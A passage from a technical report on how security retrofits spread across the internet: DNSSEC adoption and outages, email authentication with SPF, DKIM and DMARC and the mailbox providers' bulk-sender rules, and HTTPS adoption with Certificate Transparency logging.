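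### Two adoption rates

In 2025 the DNSSEC validation rate, the share of users whose resolver checks signatures, reached 36%, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The secure delegation rate, the share of domains with a DS record at the parent, reached 7%. A resolver needs this record to connect a domain's signatures to the root. People often quote the validation rate as "DNSSEC adoption", but it reflects the choices of resolver operators, not domain owners.

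The two rates differ so much mainly because a few companies can turn on validation for millions of people, who never notice, while signing has to be set up and maintained separately for each of several hundred million domains. APNIC's chief scientist, Geoff Huston, estimated in *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) that Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers accounted for about half of all validation. In Ghana, an extreme case, about 99% of measured users have validating resolvers, but the country's own domain, .gh, is unsigned, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*.

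Use of DNSSEC validation can also fall. Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* lists places where providers had recently turned validation on, such as India (60% of users), and others where they had turned it off, such as Portugal (10%).

Neither rate measures how often DNSSEC protects a lookup, because a few popular names account for much of the traffic. Huston found in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had not signed their main domains. About 3% of the queries reaching Cloudflare's resolver were for signed names. Since about 30% of users had validation at the time, he estimated that DNSSEC protected roughly 1% of all DNS queries.

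The share of queries for signed names has since risen to 10.36% in September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*, although part of a recent jump had already reversed. Huston's method would now give roughly 4%, still small for a protocol of this age.

### Why most domain owners don't sign

DNSSEC works better than BGPsec when only partly deployed, because a domain owner needs only the zones above theirs to be signed, and for nearly all domains they already are. An owner who signs today immediately protects every user whose resolver checks signatures.

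But mistakes affect the same users. With 36% of users behind validating resolvers, signing protects them from forged answers, and a bad signature cuts them off from the domain. If more resolvers start to validate, the benefit and the risk grow together, so wider validation doesn't by itself make signing more worthwhile. Whether signing is worthwhile depends more on how often the owner expects to make a mistake, compared with how often anyone will forge the domain's answers and how much harm a forgery would do.

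For a website, forgery costs less than it used to. HTTPS already makes it hard to impersonate a site, because an attacker who diverts the traffic still lacks the site's certificate. Mistakes, meanwhile, are well documented. CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data* and Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) describe these among others:

| Domain | Date | What went wrong | Duration |
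|---|---|---|---|
| slack.com | 2021 | A bug in Amazon's signing service | 24 hours for some users |
| .fj (Fiji) | March 2022 | The operator changed keys without updating the DS record | About 14 hours |
| .nz (New Zealand) | May 2023 | A key change followed timing that was out of date | About 13 hours |
| .ru (Russia) | January 2024 | Faulty key software | About 4 hours |
| .de (Germany) | May 2026 | Faulty key software | About 3 hours |

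Slack's engineers tried to turn off DNSSEC by removing the DS record from .com, but resolvers could keep their cached copies for 24 hours. The company had to ask Google, Cloudflare and individual internet providers to clear those copies manually. A domain owner considering DNSSEC could reasonably worry more about this difficulty in turning it off than about the original bug.

The German outage affected even domain owners who had never signed their domains. DENIC's *Final Report* explains that during a routine key change, the registry's software created three key pairs under one identifier and loaded each into a different signing device. DENIC had published only one of the public keys, so about two-thirds of the new signatures were invalid. The fault could not appear in DENIC's test system because it had only one signing device. Monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures, but DENIC's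 systems mishandled the alerts.

The invalid signatures included those on statements that a domain has no DS record. Resolvers therefore rejected answers for unsigned domains too, among them amazon.de and spiegel.de, according to IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026). Cloudflare eventually restored service by treating all of .de as unsigned. Its engineers accepted that this exposed users to real forgeries, reasoning that nobody "would prefer a SERVFAIL over an unvalidated response". That was probably right for those three hours, but it means that operators can suspend even a strict check when rejection affects enough people.

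Effort, as well as risk, discourages domain owners from adopting DNSSEC. Ramil Mastiyev, who works at Huawei, argues in CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* that owners hold back because signing commits them to indefinite maintenance. In 2026 he scored 905 domains from twelve sectors with a tool he had built.

| Sector | Domains with DNSSEC |
|---|---|
| Government, outside the US signing mandate | 33.8% |
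| DNS and hosting infrastructure | 29.2% |
| Financial services | 25.3% |
| Universities | 24% |
| Largest cloud companies | 20.4% |
| Museums | 15.5% |
| Internet providers | 15% |
| Mid-sized cloud companies | 11.8% |
| Healthcare | 10.8% |
| General hosting | 8% |
| News media | 7.2% |
| Sports brands | 2.9% |

Mastiyev concludes that institutional habit matters more than engineering skill, because governments have higher signing rates than the largest cloud companies. The data can't really support this. He chose the domains himself, and the sectors are small. The sports figure amounts to 3 domains out of 102. He also compares well-known organisations with a 7% global rate that includes vast numbers of obscure or unused domains, so most sectors would be expected to beat it. His text ranks universities and museums above the companies that build DNSSEC tools, but his own table contradicts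 this. The one fairly safe conclusion is that skilled engineers are not enough to make a company sign its domains.

### Whether DNSSEC is worth finishing

Huston called DNSSEC "half-cooked" in 2023 and concluded that its overhead and fragility far outweigh the benefit of guarding against "a rather obscure threat model". He notes that signatures make replies larger, which can force a slower connection. Most devices also leave the checking to their resolver, so an attacker between the device and the resolver can still forge an answer. He also argues that incentives are a problem, since the biggest services have looked at DNSSEC and decided against it.

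Experience hasn't settled the matter because outages are public and easy to count, while a blocked forgery looks to the user like any other failed lookup. In a 2021 argument on the network operators' mailing list, one participant said DNSSEC had prevented "literally 0" attacks. Mark Andrews objected that nobody could know this without investigating every failed validation. Ohta (2021) answered that comparing the rejected answers with those from plain DNS would almost always be enough.

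SIDN replies in *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* that DNSSEC is no more complex than other systems built on public-key cryptography, and that .nl runs it at scale without trouble. It also points out that more than web browsing depends on DNS. DANE, a way to secure connections between mail servers, requires DNSSEC, and some proposals for discovering AI agents rely on it too. Web certificates also depend on DNS, because the authorities that issue them often use it to confirm that an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who can fool that check could obtain a genuine certificate.

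Other defenders think DNSSEC's reputation is out of date. Barbara Jantzen of deSEC, a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, traces much of that reputation to a critical essay from 2015 and a volunteers' list of outages. In CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test*, which more than 60 people in the industry endorsed, she objects that raw counts of failures mean little without rates. That's a fair criticism of the list, though .de failed in 2026 with a month-old signing system.

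Huston's argument is the stronger one for popular websites that already use HTTPS, and SIDN itself accepts that large operators evidently see more risk than benefit in DNSSEC. The argument about certificates is harder to dismiss, because signing protects a domain as long as certificate authorities check the signatures, even if few ordinary users do. The German outage is also a reason not to leave DNSSEC half finished, because a mistake by a signed registry can take down unsigned domains, which get none of the protection.

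### Registry discounts in the Netherlands

About 60% of .nl domains had DNSSEC in early 2023, compared with 4.3% of .com domains. The number of signed .com domains had grown from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million.

SIDN paid registrars, the companies that sell domains to the public, to sign those domains. The rate was €0.20 per signed name per year, with deductions for errors, according to slides published by eco, the German internet industry association. This was about 6% of the €3.40 wholesale price quoted in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019). The payment would probably have mattered little to the owner of a single domain, but a registrar with a million signed names could earn €200,000 a year.

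The plan was to persuade a few registrars that also ran DNS for their customers. Such a company holds the keys and can send the DS records to the registry itself, so it can sign every customer's domain without any action from them. Growth therefore depended on a few companies. The slides show signed names rising from 9,842 to 289,544 in one step as large registrars joined, and later falling from 456,910 to 392,693, apparently when one of them had technical difficulties. The total passed two million in December 2014, when another large registrar started signing, as York (2014) reports in *Congratulations To .NL For Passing 2 Million DNSSEC-Signed Domains*.

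The discount was one of several causes. The Dutch government put DNSSEC on its "comply or explain" list of standards, and PowerDNS, a widely used DNS program, began to support it. But *Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment*, presented at the IETF, also gives incentives as the likely reason that about half of domains in .nl and Sweden's .se used DNSSEC, compared with about 1% in .com, .net and .org.

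Paying for signatures has drawbacks. SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics* explains that the registry later limited the discount to domains signed with secure, modern algorithms. Growth also slowed to one or two percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, according to SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*. Success in one country has little effect on the global figures, since .nl received only 0.4% of the queries at Cloudflare's resolver in 2023, compared with 46% for .com.

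### Automatic DS updates

A discount gives registrars a reason to sign domains, while automation makes signing easier and less risky for everyone else. The awkward step has always been getting the DS record to the parent zone, which can mean copying a long string of characters from the DNS operator's website into the registrar's.

With automation, the DNS operator requests a DS record by publishing it in the domain's zone. To change keys, it signs this request with the old key, which the parent already trusts. The registry or registrar verifies the request and updates the record. A domain being signed for the first time has no old key, so the parent relies on the DNS operator's own signed domain to authenticate the request.

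Registries in Switzerland, Czechia, Sweden, South Africa and several other countries already do this. They handle details such as error reports differently, so *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen, 2026), which the IETF published as RFC 10026 in July 2026, sets out common rules. Before changing anything, the parent must confirm that all of the domain's servers return the same request and that the domain will still validate afterwards. It should also tell resolvers to store the new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, which would have allowed Slack to undo its DS record in minutes.

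Automation reduces the owner's chance of making a mistake, which wider validation does not change. It is less clear how many more owners would sign their domains. Most registries that have automated are in places where DNSSEC was already common, so their high signing rates are weak evidence that automation leads more owners to sign. Automation also would not have prevented the German outage, which began inside the registry.

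Registries for generic domains can't use automatic updates until ICANN approves them. ICANN's security committee had listed operational questions that needed answers first, and RFC 10026 was written to answer them. Approval was still pending in August 2026. Mastiyev defends the caution because an error in a procedure that every generic registry and registrar follows would not be confined to one country's domain. The delay keeps automatic updates out of .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of all the domains in the world.

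## Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

SIDN paid registrars to get Dutch domains signed, but the largest mailbox providers had more leverage. From 2024 they required bulk senders to use three email retrofits, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to get mail delivered to their users, and owners updated millions of domains within weeks. However, the providers did not require owners to request that forged messages be blocked, and the owners of more than half of the popular domains with a DMARC record still don't request it.

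### Why anyone can write any sender address

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). It dates from 1982 and has no built-in way to verify a sender (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, *Lazy Gatekeepers*, 2023).

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects, and undeliverable mail goes back to that address. The recipient sees the other address, which is in the From line inside the message. The two often differ for good reasons, such as when a newsletter company sends mail for a shop.

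SMTP does not require either address to be true. Like the client's name in an MCP request, the From line contains whatever the sender's software puts there, so a fraudster can write alerts@bank.example as easily as the bank can. The receiving server can directly observe only the IP address of the machine that connected to it.

### How the three mechanisms work

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, uses that IP address. A domain's owner publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may send its mail. For example, the record `v=spf1 mx -all` authorises the domain's own mail servers and no others. The receiving server looks up the record for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether it authorises the connecting machine.

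Many of these lists are too broad to be much use. Czybik and colleagues found SPF records on 60.2% of the million most popular domains in 2023, but 34.7% of the domains in their wider study authorised more than 100,000 addresses. Even with a short list, SPF doesn't check the From line, so a fraudster can put their own domain in the envelope, pass SPF, and still show the recipient the bank's address.

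With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs the message and names the domain it is signing for. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS to verify the signature. The signature survives forwarding as long as nobody changes the signed parts. But any domain can sign any message, so a fraudster can attach a valid signature from their own domain.

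Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) connects both checks to the From line. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the one in the From line. (Normally a subdomain is close enough, so news.bank.example can vouch for bank.example.)

The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. Under `p=none` the owner expresses no preference, under `p=quarantine` the owner considers them suspicious, and under `p=reject`, clearly invalid. The same record can give an address where receivers send daily reports listing the servers that sent mail in the domain's name and whether that mail passed.

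The current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets receivers decide whether to follow a domain owner's policy. It also puts look-alike domains and misleading display names out of scope. If a fraudster registers bank-alerts.example and sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, the fraudster's messages pass the checks.

### One forged message and one forwarded message

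Suppose a fraudster sends a bank customer a message with alerts@bank.example in the From line, but uses their own domain for the envelope sender and the DKIM signature. SPF and DKIM both pass because they check the fraudster's domain. DMARC fails because that domain doesn't match bank.example.

The bank then sends Jones a genuine message at jones@alumni.example.edu, an address that her old university forwards to her real mailbox. Her mailbox provider receives the message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The bank's DKIM signature is intact and matches the From line, so DMARC passes. If the bank had relied on SPF alone, its genuine message would have failed DMARC, as the forgery did.

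This is what happens to each message if the receiver follows the bank's policy:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | `p=none` | `p=quarantine` | `p=reject` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Fails | Delivered, unless a spam filter catches it | Spam folder | Refused |
| Forwarded, signed by the bank | Fails | Passes for the bank | Passes | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
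| Forwarded, unsigned | Fails | No signature | Fails | Delivered, unless a spam filter catches it | Spam folder | Refused |

DMARC therefore has the same mild fallback as DNSSEC for domains that don't participate, because receivers handle their mail as before. The `p=none` policy adds a second fallback, in which the domain owner participates but messages that fail DMARC still get through.

### What broke in 2014

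The DMARC policy `p=reject` suits a bank that sends its customers only automated notices. In April 2014, Yahoo and AOL applied it to their consumer domains, whose users also posted to mailing lists.

A mailing list sends each member's message on to all the others. Many lists add a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature. SPF can pass, but only for the list's own domain. A Yahoo user's post therefore failed DMARC, and providers that followed Yahoo's policy refused it.

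The damage spread to people with no connection to Yahoo. When a provider refuses a message, list software may treat the recipient's mailbox as dead and cancel the subscription. These people could therefore be dropped from a list because someone with a Yahoo address had posted to it. List software has since added workarounds, according to the IETF's 2026 standard. Some lists replace the author's address in the From line with their own, which gets the message through but hides the address that the From line is meant to show.

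The episode gave domain owners good reason to be cautious about enforcement. The standard advises against `p=reject` for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists. Owners who want it anyway should first spend at least a month at `p=none` and then an equally long period at `p=quarantine`, reading the reports throughout. The standard also forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because of `p=reject`, but it acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that its advice is unlikely to change this. For an owner who can't count on that leniency, `p=none` is the only setting certain not to lose any mail.

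Outside email services are another obstacle to enforcement. A company may send invoices through one, newsletters through another and job offers through a third, and each needs to sign with a matching domain before the company can safely enforce DMARC. The IETF acknowledges that this may take many months of reading reports. It is hard to tell how much of the delay since 2014 comes from this work and how much from fear of breaking mailing lists.

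The IETF was also slow to standardize DMARC. The original specification was an informational document rather than a standard, and the revision joined the standards track only on 20 May 2026, according to DMARC.org's *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026). By then the big mailbox providers had been requiring DMARC for more than two years.

### The bulk-sender rules

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%. The post also announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, with Yahoo's support. Microsoft followed in May 2025. *Microsoft Joins the Club* (Spam Resource, 2025) counts Apple's iCloud Mail as the fourth large consumer provider to require authentication.

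The details come from Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*:

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
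| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both must pass |
| From line | Must match the SPF or DKIM domain | Must match the SPF or DKIM domain | Must match the SPF or DKIM domain |
| DMARC record | Required; `p=none` is enough | Required; `p=none` is enough | Required; `p=none` is enough, `p=reject` recommended |
| Smaller senders | SPF or DKIM | SPF or DKIM | All three strongly recommended |

Google and Yahoo also require bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Yahoo decides who counts as a bulk sender, according to Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*. Google permanently classes a domain as a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold, and counts mail from its subdomains towards the total.

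Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first returned temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant messages, with codes that identified the problem, and planned to start rejecting some in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. In November 2025 it increased enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections. Under Microsoft's policy, non-compliant bulk mail goes to the junk folder and may later be rejected if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

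Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists milder penalties for not publishing a DMARC record than for breaking the other rules. Bulk senders whose messages fail SPF or DKIM can face permanent rejection. The listed penalties for a missing DMARC record are a temporary slowdown and the loss of Google's help with delivery problems. Google also exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the rule about matching domains, which avoids a repeat of the 2014 mailing-list failures.

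Accepting `p=none` was a sensible way to get the rules adopted. If Google had required `p=reject`, senders with a forgotten billing service or an unsigned newsletter would have been asking every email provider to refuse their own genuine mail. Gmail's users would have missed some of it and blamed Gmail. Requiring `p=reject` would also have contradicted the IETF's advice for domains with mailing-list users.

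### More authentication, little more enforcement

Domain owners responded quickly to the rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains gained authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. An earlier appeal that carried no penalty had much less effect. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faults in their SPF records, and two weeks later the operators had corrected 3.3% of the faulty entries.

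In October 2024, Google gave Forbes figures on the effect on mail, which Valimail later repeated. Google said Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following best practice. It did not publish its method with these figures. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, more than 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

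A fall in unauthenticated mail also doesn't mean that fraud fell. Some of the drop probably came from legitimate newsletters whose senders set up DKIM, and fraudsters can authenticate their own domains. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits new security features, chiefly AI filters, and doesn't mention the sender rules.

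Many domain owners did no more than the rules required. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the million most popular in July 2026. Only 46.9% of them enforced it by applying `p=quarantine` or `p=reject` to all failing mail. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, was a bare `p=none` with no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains had the same record without the final semicolon. Together these make up about a fifth of all the DMARC records.

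Other counts from 2026 cover different sets of domains. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, looked at the top 100,000 domains. EasyDMARC (2026) looked at the top 1.8 million, and Azad, of the email-security company DMARCguard, looked at 5.5 million.

| Count | Domains with a DMARC record | Share of those that enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chenard, top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64% |
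| Berezin, top million | About 46% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC, top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% |
| Azad, 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42% |

EasyDMARC, DMARCguard and Chenard's company, Palisade, all work in email authentication and have an interest in drawing attention to the gap. But the records are public, and the four counts agree fairly well after allowing for popular domains being better run.

Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules "demonstrably did not" move DMARC from published to enforced, but his figures don't quite prove this. The rules brought in many new domains at `p=none`, which lowers the share that enforce even if more domains enforce than before. EasyDMARC does report a rise in the number of enforcing domains, to 411,935. Still, Berezin found that the share had fallen by another 0.44 percentage points in the latest thirty days, more than two years after the rules began, so the owners of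 the new domains are evidently slow to start enforcing. Many of them couldn't enforce safely, because they receive no reports. Chenard found no reporting address on 20.7% of the DMARC records in his sample.

A `p=none` record without reports "protects nobody", as Berezin also writes, but the providers' rules give some protection of their own. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains that once a domain passes the threshold, all messages using it in the From line must pass DMARC. Microsoft should therefore reject a forgery of a large retailer's address, just as it would a badly configured newsletter, whatever policy the retailer has published. These rules cover only consumer mailboxes, so an employee whose company runs its own mail server can still receive the forgery.

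### A mandate for `p=reject`

The US government asked for more than the mailbox providers did. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 18-01, which gave federal civilian agencies a year to reach `p=reject`. This can be difficult for an agency because many offices and outside contractors may send mail in its name, but the government could order the agencies to do the work and would itself bear the consequences of any lost mail.

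The evidence for the directive's effect is limited. Azad found DMARC records on 76.4% of .gov domains in February 2026, compared with 30.4% of all the domains he scanned, and considers this among the clearest evidence that mandates work. But he also found them on 84.0% of .edu domains, which are used mainly by American universities, and the directive doesn't apply to universities. It also doesn't apply to the state and local governments that use .gov. The 76.4% includes published records of any kind, so it doesn't show how many agencies reached `p=reject`, and without an earlier figure we can't tell what the directive changed.

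Large companies also enforce DMARC at high rates without such an order. EasyDMARC reports that 95% of Fortune 500 companies publish DMARC and more than 80% enforce it. They have famous names to protect and staff to track down every service that sends their mail. Just over half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private American companies, were still only monitoring. The directive may well have forced agencies to find the staff and time, but resources seem to explain at least as much of the difference between domains as legal obligation does.

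### Concentration and its cost to small operators

Google and Yahoo could impose their rules because bulk senders need to reach their users. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion, according to Wen. A shop that refuses to set up DKIM loses access to its customers on Gmail, but Gmail loses very little. No single network or resolver operator had similar power over the owners of address blocks or domain names.

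The same companies increasingly handle other organisations' mail too. Berezin found that Google receives mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept any, and Microsoft for 16.8%, a combined 38.6%. The next named provider has 1.9%. The share of domains running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026.

The 38.6% figure covers the domains of businesses and other organisations, whereas Google's rules apply only to personal Gmail accounts and Microsoft's to its consumer services, so the companies have yet to use most of this power. If they extended the rules to their business customers' mailboxes, senders would find them even harder to avoid, but a filtering mistake at either company would also affect far more mail.

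To reach Gmail, someone who runs a mail server for a club or a family needs SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection and correct DNS entries, but not a DMARC record. Their mail also has to pass filters whose workings they can't see. Sean Kamath, a small operator, replied to Berezin's article that Google usually marks mail from his family's two servers as spam, and that Hotmail rejects it because of a block list. He had considered a DMARC policy of `p=quarantine` but feared it would make things worse, and he had no time to process the reports.

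Correct configuration doesn't always get mail delivered. A sender commenting on *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's announcement of its 2025 rules, reported that Outlook.com had been rejecting business-critical messages for days although they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another commenter suggested that the domains didn't match, but DMARC shouldn't pass in that case.

These are individual complaints. Self-hosting was declining long before 2024, so the bulk-sender rules can't be the main cause, but they give the remaining operators another reason to move to Google or Microsoft. Small operators also have little recourse when a filter is wrong. Google doesn't accept requests from email providers to be put on an approved list, and it helps with delivery problems only for bulk senders that meet every requirement.

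## The web: HTTPS and Certificate Transparency

Browser makers had even more leverage over websites than the large mailbox providers had over senders. The web's main security retrofit, HTTPS, is nearly complete. Chrome users loaded around 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020. Browser makers then enforced a second retrofit, Certificate Transparency, which let the public inspect the companies that vouch for websites.

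### What HTTPS adds

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages as readable text. Anyone along the route, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or change a page. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. This keeps the contents private, exposes tampering, and lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right server, as Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. An eavesdropper can still see how much data passes and, often, the site's name.

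The browser confirms the server's identity with a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the site. The authority's own certificate is usually signed by a root certificate, and browsers come with a list of roots they trust. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 certificate authority owners in Chrome's programme.

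Browsers have supported HTTPS since the mid-1990s, so a site that turned it on protected all its visitors at once. DNSSEC is about as old but lacked this early support in client software. Mistakes are also easier to undo with HTTPS than with DNSSEC. If a certificate expires, most visitors get a warning they can click past, and the owner can fix the problem by installing a new one.

### Encrypted page loads since 2015

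The best long-run evidence comes from usage statistics that browsers send to their makers. The figures below come from VentureBeat, Google (2016), Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | What Chrome measured | HTTPS share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Pages loaded on Android | About 30% |
| November 2016 | Pages loaded on desktop | More than 50% |
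| 2017 | Traffic on Android | 64% |
| About 2020 | Pages loaded, all platforms | 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Pages loaded from public sites | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

These percentages depend on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each read the same nine unencrypted search results. One opens every result in a new tab and loads Google's encrypted page only once, so 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to Google after each result, so 50% of his do. Small differences between the figures therefore mean little, but a rise from about a third to over 95% is far too large to be explained by how page loads are counted.

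Page loads are also heavily weighted toward popular sites. In February 2017, when most desktop page loads already used HTTPS, only 10% of the million most popular sites used it by default. Felt and colleagues predicted that the less popular sites would take another five years to adopt HTTPS unless a tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough.

### What drove the growth

Let's Encrypt was probably the main reason small sites adopted HTTPS. Previously, a certificate usually cost money, and an administrator had to request, install and renew it by hand. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the slow spread of encryption to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work. Software on the web server requests a certificate,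 proves control of the domain, and renews the certificate before it expires. Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017 and is now the largest certificate authority on the web.

Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of the top million sites that offered HTTPS rose from 30% to 40%. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which could turn on HTTPS for many customers at once, but they do not separate the two effects. The number of certificates is a poor measure of adoption. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that, early on, only 54% of domains used the Let's Encrypt certificates they had obtained. Encrypted browsing was also growing before Let's Encrypt opened, so that earlier growth must have had other causes.

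In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 Chrome started labelling all HTTP pages "Not Secure". Neowin reports that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in 2017, up from 37 a year earlier. Many popular sites had already switched when the first warnings appeared, though some may have been preparing for them.

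The labels probably worked mainly on site owners who did not want them on their pages. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that visitors can overlook a label, and that it appears only after their data has been exposed. HTTP also survives as a fallback even on sites that have adopted HTTPS. When an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, the label never appears, although an attacker can exploit that first connection.

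HTTPS growth levelled off after 2020, and Chrome's makers adopted a stronger measure. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening a public HTTP site that they have not visited recently. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The rule would have been unbearable in 2015 because most pages would have triggered it. It exempts private addresses such as 192.168.0.1. Many networks use the same private address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to verify. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many had never given switching any attention, although it wasn't especially hard for them.

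Browser makers gave site owners a more positive reason to switch by reserving new features for HTTPS pages, including service workers (scripts that can let a site work offline) and access to a visitor's location. Felt and colleagues attribute growth among top sites partly to demand for these features. That is a plausible judgement from people who worked on browsers, but they did not compare sites that wanted the features with sites that didn't.

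The evidence for search ranking is weaker still. Google began favouring HTTPS sites in 2014, but called this "a very lightweight signal". It may have mattered more by reassuring sites that were worried about switching. CNET, a technology news site, had feared that HTTPS would hurt its search ranking, speed and advertising prices, but all three improved after it switched, according to Justia (2017). This is one company's account, given at Google's own conference.

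The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from a 2015 White House order requiring federal agencies to use HTTPS. By early 2017, the share of executive-branch .gov domains using it had risen from a clear minority to a clear majority, ahead of the private sector, according to 18F (2017), a US government technology office. These domains are a tiny part of the web, though, so the order explains little of the worldwide rise.

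### DigiNotar and the trouble with authorities

Wider use of HTTPS made certificate authorities more important. A serious weakness of the system was that any authority browsers trusted could issue a certificate for any domain, so a site's security depended on companies its owner might never have heard of.

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for all of google.com. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users, mostly in Iran. Investigators later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. Most browsers accepted the certificate because its signature was valid. Chrome, however, had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites should use, and in late August it showed a warning to an Iranian user, who asked about it on a Google forum.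 DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but had not disclosed it. Browser makers withdrew their trust in the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

Compromises of this kind prompted several additions to web security, which Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mission Accomplished?*. One, key pinning, let any site tell browsers which keys to accept, as Google had done in Chrome. Pinning could block a false certificate outright, but a site owner who lost the pinned keys would lock out visitors. Only 0.5% of the top million sites used pinning in February 2017, and Chrome later dropped it.

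Certificate Transparency (CT), which Google engineers designed and the IETF published in 2013, is less ambitious. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it can't keep that certificate secret if it wants browsers to accept it. CT also requires work from a few dozen authorities rather than millions of site owners.

### How logging works

CT adds public logs to the ordinary procedure for issuing a certificate:

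1. The authority checks the applicant as before, then sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, normally 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the site.
4. A visitor's browser checks that the timestamps come from logs its maker recognises, and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
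5. Monitors, which are programs that read the logs continuously, look for certificates that name the domains they watch.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that requiring timestamps from more than one log makes it harder for a certificate authority and a dishonest log operator to hide a certificate together.

A log must also be append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but not alter or remove them unnoticed. CT achieves this with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single character of the data changes the fingerprint. Suppose a log holds four certificates, C1 to C4. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, the root:

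```
            R4
          /    \
       H12      H34
      /   \    /   \
     H1   H2  H3   H4
     |    |   |    |
     C1   C2  C3   C4
```

The log signs the root, R4, and publishes it. An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the tree. To check C3, an auditor needs only H4 and H12 from the log. The auditor hashes C3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34. If the result equals R4, the log contains C3. Doubling the number of certificates adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

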